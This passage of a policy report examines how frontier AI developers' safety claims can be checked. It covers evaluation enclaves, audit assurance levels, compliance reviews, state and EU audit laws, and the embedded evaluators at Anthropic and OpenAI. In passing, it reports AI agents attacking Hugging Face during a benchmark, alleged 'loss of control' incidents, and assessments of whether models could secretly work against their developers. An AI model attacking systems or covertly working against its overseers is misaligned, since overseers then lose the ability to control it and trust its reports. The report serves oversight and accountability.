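This would provide strong evidence that the developer had run the test, and on which model. It would have made a case like o3's easier to clear up, because the fingerprint of the version OpenAI tested would not have matched that of the released one. It would also keep the questions secret, so the developer could not train the model to answer them.

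But a signed record covers only one run. A developer could run the test ten times and publish only the best result, unless the enclave automatically added every run to a log that the developer could not edit. Tests run outside the enclave would still not appear in the log.

The record also has to cover the harness, because Astra would have had the same fingerprint and a valid signature both when it scored 62.7% and when it scored 99.9%.

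The hardware also cannot show whether the test was any good. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into programs by using a specified flaw. METR reports that the benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. An enclave would have certified the scores even though many of the tasks could not be done. Someone would still have to review the questions, decide which abilities matter and judge how high a score is dangerous.

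Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would use enclaves to check evidence from inside a model. The evaluator would repeat the developer's three analyses within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single H100 chip. An independent body could set the minimum standards in advance so the developer could not negotiate easier ones. The evaluator would have to publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the developer's results.

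They think probes and some of the smaller experiments are already feasible in enclaves for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For models with more than 405 billion parameters, current enclaves would add too much overhead. Comparing a model before and after safety training would also require the developer to let the enclave use the original model, which developers guard closely. The method is therefore least practical for the largest models, whose developers make some of the most consequential safety claims.

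## What do AI audits and audit laws require, and what do they leave unchecked?

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. California and New York also regulate these companies but let them decide whether to have outside audits. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside researchers unusually deep access, though each company chose the researchers and limited what they could see. None of these arrangements would reliably catch a developer that set out to deceive its auditor.

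### Four levels of assurance

An AI audit can range from three weeks of questioning a model to several years of watching everything a company does. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Reliance on the developer's word | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Heavy | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
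| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, and staff | Partial; the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself | Months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and decisions, with a right to examine anything | Little | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and tests on the chips | Almost none; the auditor assumes the developer may cheat | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

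An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would accept the developer's description of its other models without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. These checks could expose a developer that published only its best results, but they could not reveal a hidden training run.

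An AAL-3 auditor would track the developer's computing power closely enough to notice an undeclared run above an agreed size. The audit could still fail if several parties colluded or someone tampered with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 would guard against both by using several audit teams that share no staff or tools, paying whistleblowers who reveal unexplained computing, and taking apart a sample of chips.

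In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

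The levels measure access and effort, and the paper does not estimate what share of false claims an audit at each level would catch. Researchers could measure this by planting errors, as they did with customers' balances. For example, a developer might agree to leave an unfavourable test result out of the files it gives an AAL-2 auditor, to see whether the auditor notices. Without such trials, it is hard to judge whether AAL-2 is worth several hundred thousand dollars more than AAL-1.

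Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a rule requiring audits. These contributors know more than most people about how developers limit access, but it would also be useful to have an estimate of an audit's value from people who do not sell audits.

### When the auditor checks the wrong thing

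An audit can be right about the system it examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

A developer may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. An audit of only OpenAI's public products might not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A developer might also loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit ends. It might protect customers' accounts but leave the model's parameters exposed, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

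Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Unlike a company's accounts for 31 December, which describe a fixed date, a statement about a model's safeguards can become false as soon as an engineer changes a setting.

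### Checking developers against their own promises

Many leading developers have published a safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the developer will take if a model has them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines a fairly modest kind of audit, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its framework.

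If a framework promises a test for bioweapons skill before every major release, a reviewer could compare the test and release dates and ask the staff responsible whether anyone had granted an exception. The reviewer wouldn't need to predict how a model will behave. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubted that current tests can predict this reliably. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

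The paper on compliance reviews describes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of each part of a review, including who conducts it and how much the public learns. It concludes that reviews could make developers keep their promises more often, but could also leak secrets, add costs and damage reputations. Other industries have ways to reduce these risks but not remove them.

Developers write the frameworks that compliance reviews check them against, so a developer that promises very little can comply perfectly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also assess companies against regulations and good industry practice, but the industry has few agreed technical standards for auditors to apply.

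The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, is more cautious. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to a developer's internal safety work but not a replacement for it. It would let developers decide when to call in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from any danger threshold. Limited confirmation saves effort, but it relies on the developer's own judgement of how dangerous the model is.

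The Forum's idea of third-party assessment also includes work that does not check any claim. An assessor may confirm the developer's tests or try to contradict them with different methods, but it may also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a virologist might usefully help a developer write a bioweapons test, but if the developer then announces that outside experts were involved in its safety testing, readers may think the virologist vouched for the result.

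### What the laws require

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The act applies from January 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement covers a developer of leading models if the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The developer must itself hire the independent third party that audits its compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

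| Rule | Outside check | Who chooses the checker | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 53 | Not compulsory | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Not compulsory | The developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
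| EU AI Act and code of practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer; the European Commission can also appoint experts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | The developer | None set; the accord is voluntary |

This resembles the arrangement that produced many false pollution reports in Gujarat, but it may work better if the Illinois attorney general reads the audits closely. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers must also publicly disclose their safety practices and report significant safety incidents, which the attorney general can compare with the audits.

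California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

California legislators have proposed ways to supervise auditors. The original version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This protection would reward developers for being checked, but it could also reward lenient certifiers, because developers could choose among the approved bodies. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would give the public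 somewhere to report misconduct.

In Europe, the AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice offers a detailed way to meet them. Developers who sign the code agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and can demand access to it for that purpose, including to its source code, whereas an ordinary auditor has to negotiate access with the client.

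Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026. NPR reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The word "or" gives them a lot of freedom, because an evaluator might test only one ability of one model.

A bill in Congress could replace this mixture of rules. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, would require independent audits and set a uniform standard nationwide. Depending on its final wording, the Act could strengthen the Illinois audits or override them.

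### What a false statement costs

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about whether they are following their own frameworks. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the EU Act, the Commission can fine a developer that answers a request for information incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly.

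The American fines are small compared with the money at stake. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion makes a false statement about its tests, which lets it release a model early and earn an extra $30 million. A fine of $1 million would not outweigh this gain even if it were certain. The European maximum for the same company would be $300 million, so the lie would lose money on average if the chance of that fine were above 10%.

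A developer caught lying could lose customers or face lawsuits as well as fines. But the fines are civil penalties on companies, whereas executives who certify false financial accounts risk prison. Requiring a named executive to certify the safety tests could change incentives more than a somewhat larger fine would.

### Who has to answer the auditor's questions

All these rules place their main duties on the developer. An auditor who wants a cloud provider to confirm how many chips a developer rented will probably need the developer's permission, as with a bank confirmation. SB 53 requires the developer to describe the role of outside evaluators, but does not require the evaluators to confirm the description.

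Employees have more protection but still no duty to speak. The Illinois law gives employees confidential channels for raising AI safety concerns and protects them from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster. These protections could help reveal a skipped test or an undeclared training run, which an outside supplier would not know about.

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his allegation that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Both sides in such a lawsuit can usually demand documents and sworn testimony, including from outsiders. But a court gets involved only after something has gone wrong, or appears to have, and it may take years to decide.

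To make refusals less useful in an ordinary audit, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer withholds information without a good reason. Financial auditors already do this when a client restricts their work. A law could make the practice automatic by requiring the auditor to list every request that the developer or one of its suppliers refused.

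### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, so its law is one of the few sources of evidence on how AI audit rules work in practice. An employer may use software to score or rank applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

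The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software passes women half as often as men meets the audit requirement once it publishes the figure, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

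Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers in the city and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might be ignoring the law, and an applicant can't tell which from its website.

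The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. But an applicant rejected by software may not know that software was involved. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that did not comply. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Most of the test calls they made to the city's helpline about the law also failed to reach the department.

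If all 17 were real violations, the department missed about 94% of them. Some may not have been, because deciding whether the law applies can require information that employers do not publish. Even so, the comptroller found far more problems by repeating the department's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

The Illinois law should avoid part of this problem. Only a few developers have revenue above $500 million and build leading AI models, so the attorney general can list them and will notice if one does not hire an auditor. The attorney general will find it harder to notice a developer that hires an auditor but sets the audit's scope too narrowly, as a New York employer can do by deciding that its software falls outside the law.

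### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, but neither pledge was legally binding.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

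Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can challenge these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the evaluators seem to have won concessions from Anthropic.

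METR's position is stronger than AAL-1 requires, but it falls short of AAL-3, which would let an auditor fully examine all the models, including their design. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access afterwards.

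Anthropic also chose Accenture, a large consulting company, and pays for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one partner, but the consultants who run the partnership may still not want to upset Anthropic.

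Six people will also struggle to cover a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes that Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners. He replies that a large bank gets whole teams of resident examiners, whereas six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This is a fair objection if readers expect METR to vouch for the whole company, but six people could investigate one incident or one training run thoroughly.

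### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work mostly concerns alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
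| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success | Covers a single run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

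These projects are useful, but they do not give assessors the kind of access an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

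Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

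OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to interview other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The terms for interviews matter most for attestation. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo could not report this unless it found conclusive evidence in the records or OpenAI formally confirmed the account.

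OpenAI's rule is partly justified, because an employee may be mistaken and a formal company statement is better evidence than a casual remark. But it also lets the company under review decide whether some of the most valuable testimony against it becomes public. Apollo can at least publish that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

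Employees may also say less if they fear for their jobs. Shortly before announcing the programme, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell Apollo about a skipped test.

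As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A compliance review would check that, and may be easier to do well than a search for hidden intentions in a model. Goodfire's work is closest to expert help, which the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes from confirming a developer's claims, although Goodfire will also publish some of its findings.

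OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which cover much less than Altman's pledge. The first assessments are pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer one in early 2027 with broader access. If OpenAI lets assessors read its internal messages and approach any employee, it will come much closer to what Altman promised.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

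Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company that only just met the Illinois threshold, and a much smaller share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The company's staff would also have to spend time helping the auditors, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating a full set of tests uses a lot of computing power. The burden could be serious for small developers, but the Illinois audit requirement does not apply to them.

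Leaks are a more serious worry, because an auditor who can see a model's parameters and training methods could lose them to a thief or take them to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues respond that companies already manage this risk when they let a possible buyer inspect their secrets before a merger. Auditors could work on the developer's premises and computers, with only a few seeing the most sensitive material, and could face legal penalties for leaks. These precautions reduce the risk, but they do not determine what the auditor may publish. A source told Reuters that information a developer regards as a crucial trade secret can also be relevant to how risky its model is.

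Audits can also become a box-ticking routine that misses real dangers. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and want auditors to choose their own tests instead of repeating the ones a developer has picked. They also propose a body similar to the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body would need enough staff to repeat some of the auditors' work, or it might be as ineffective as New York City's enforcement.

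The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues both acknowledge that qualified auditors are scarce. One remedy is for an accounting firm to check records of decisions and computing use while specialists test the models for dangerous abilities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators' main problem is money and that they need a viable business model. The Illinois law may create one by guaranteeing demand from 2028, but auditors will depend on the developers for their fees unless a common fund pays them, as one did in Gujarat.
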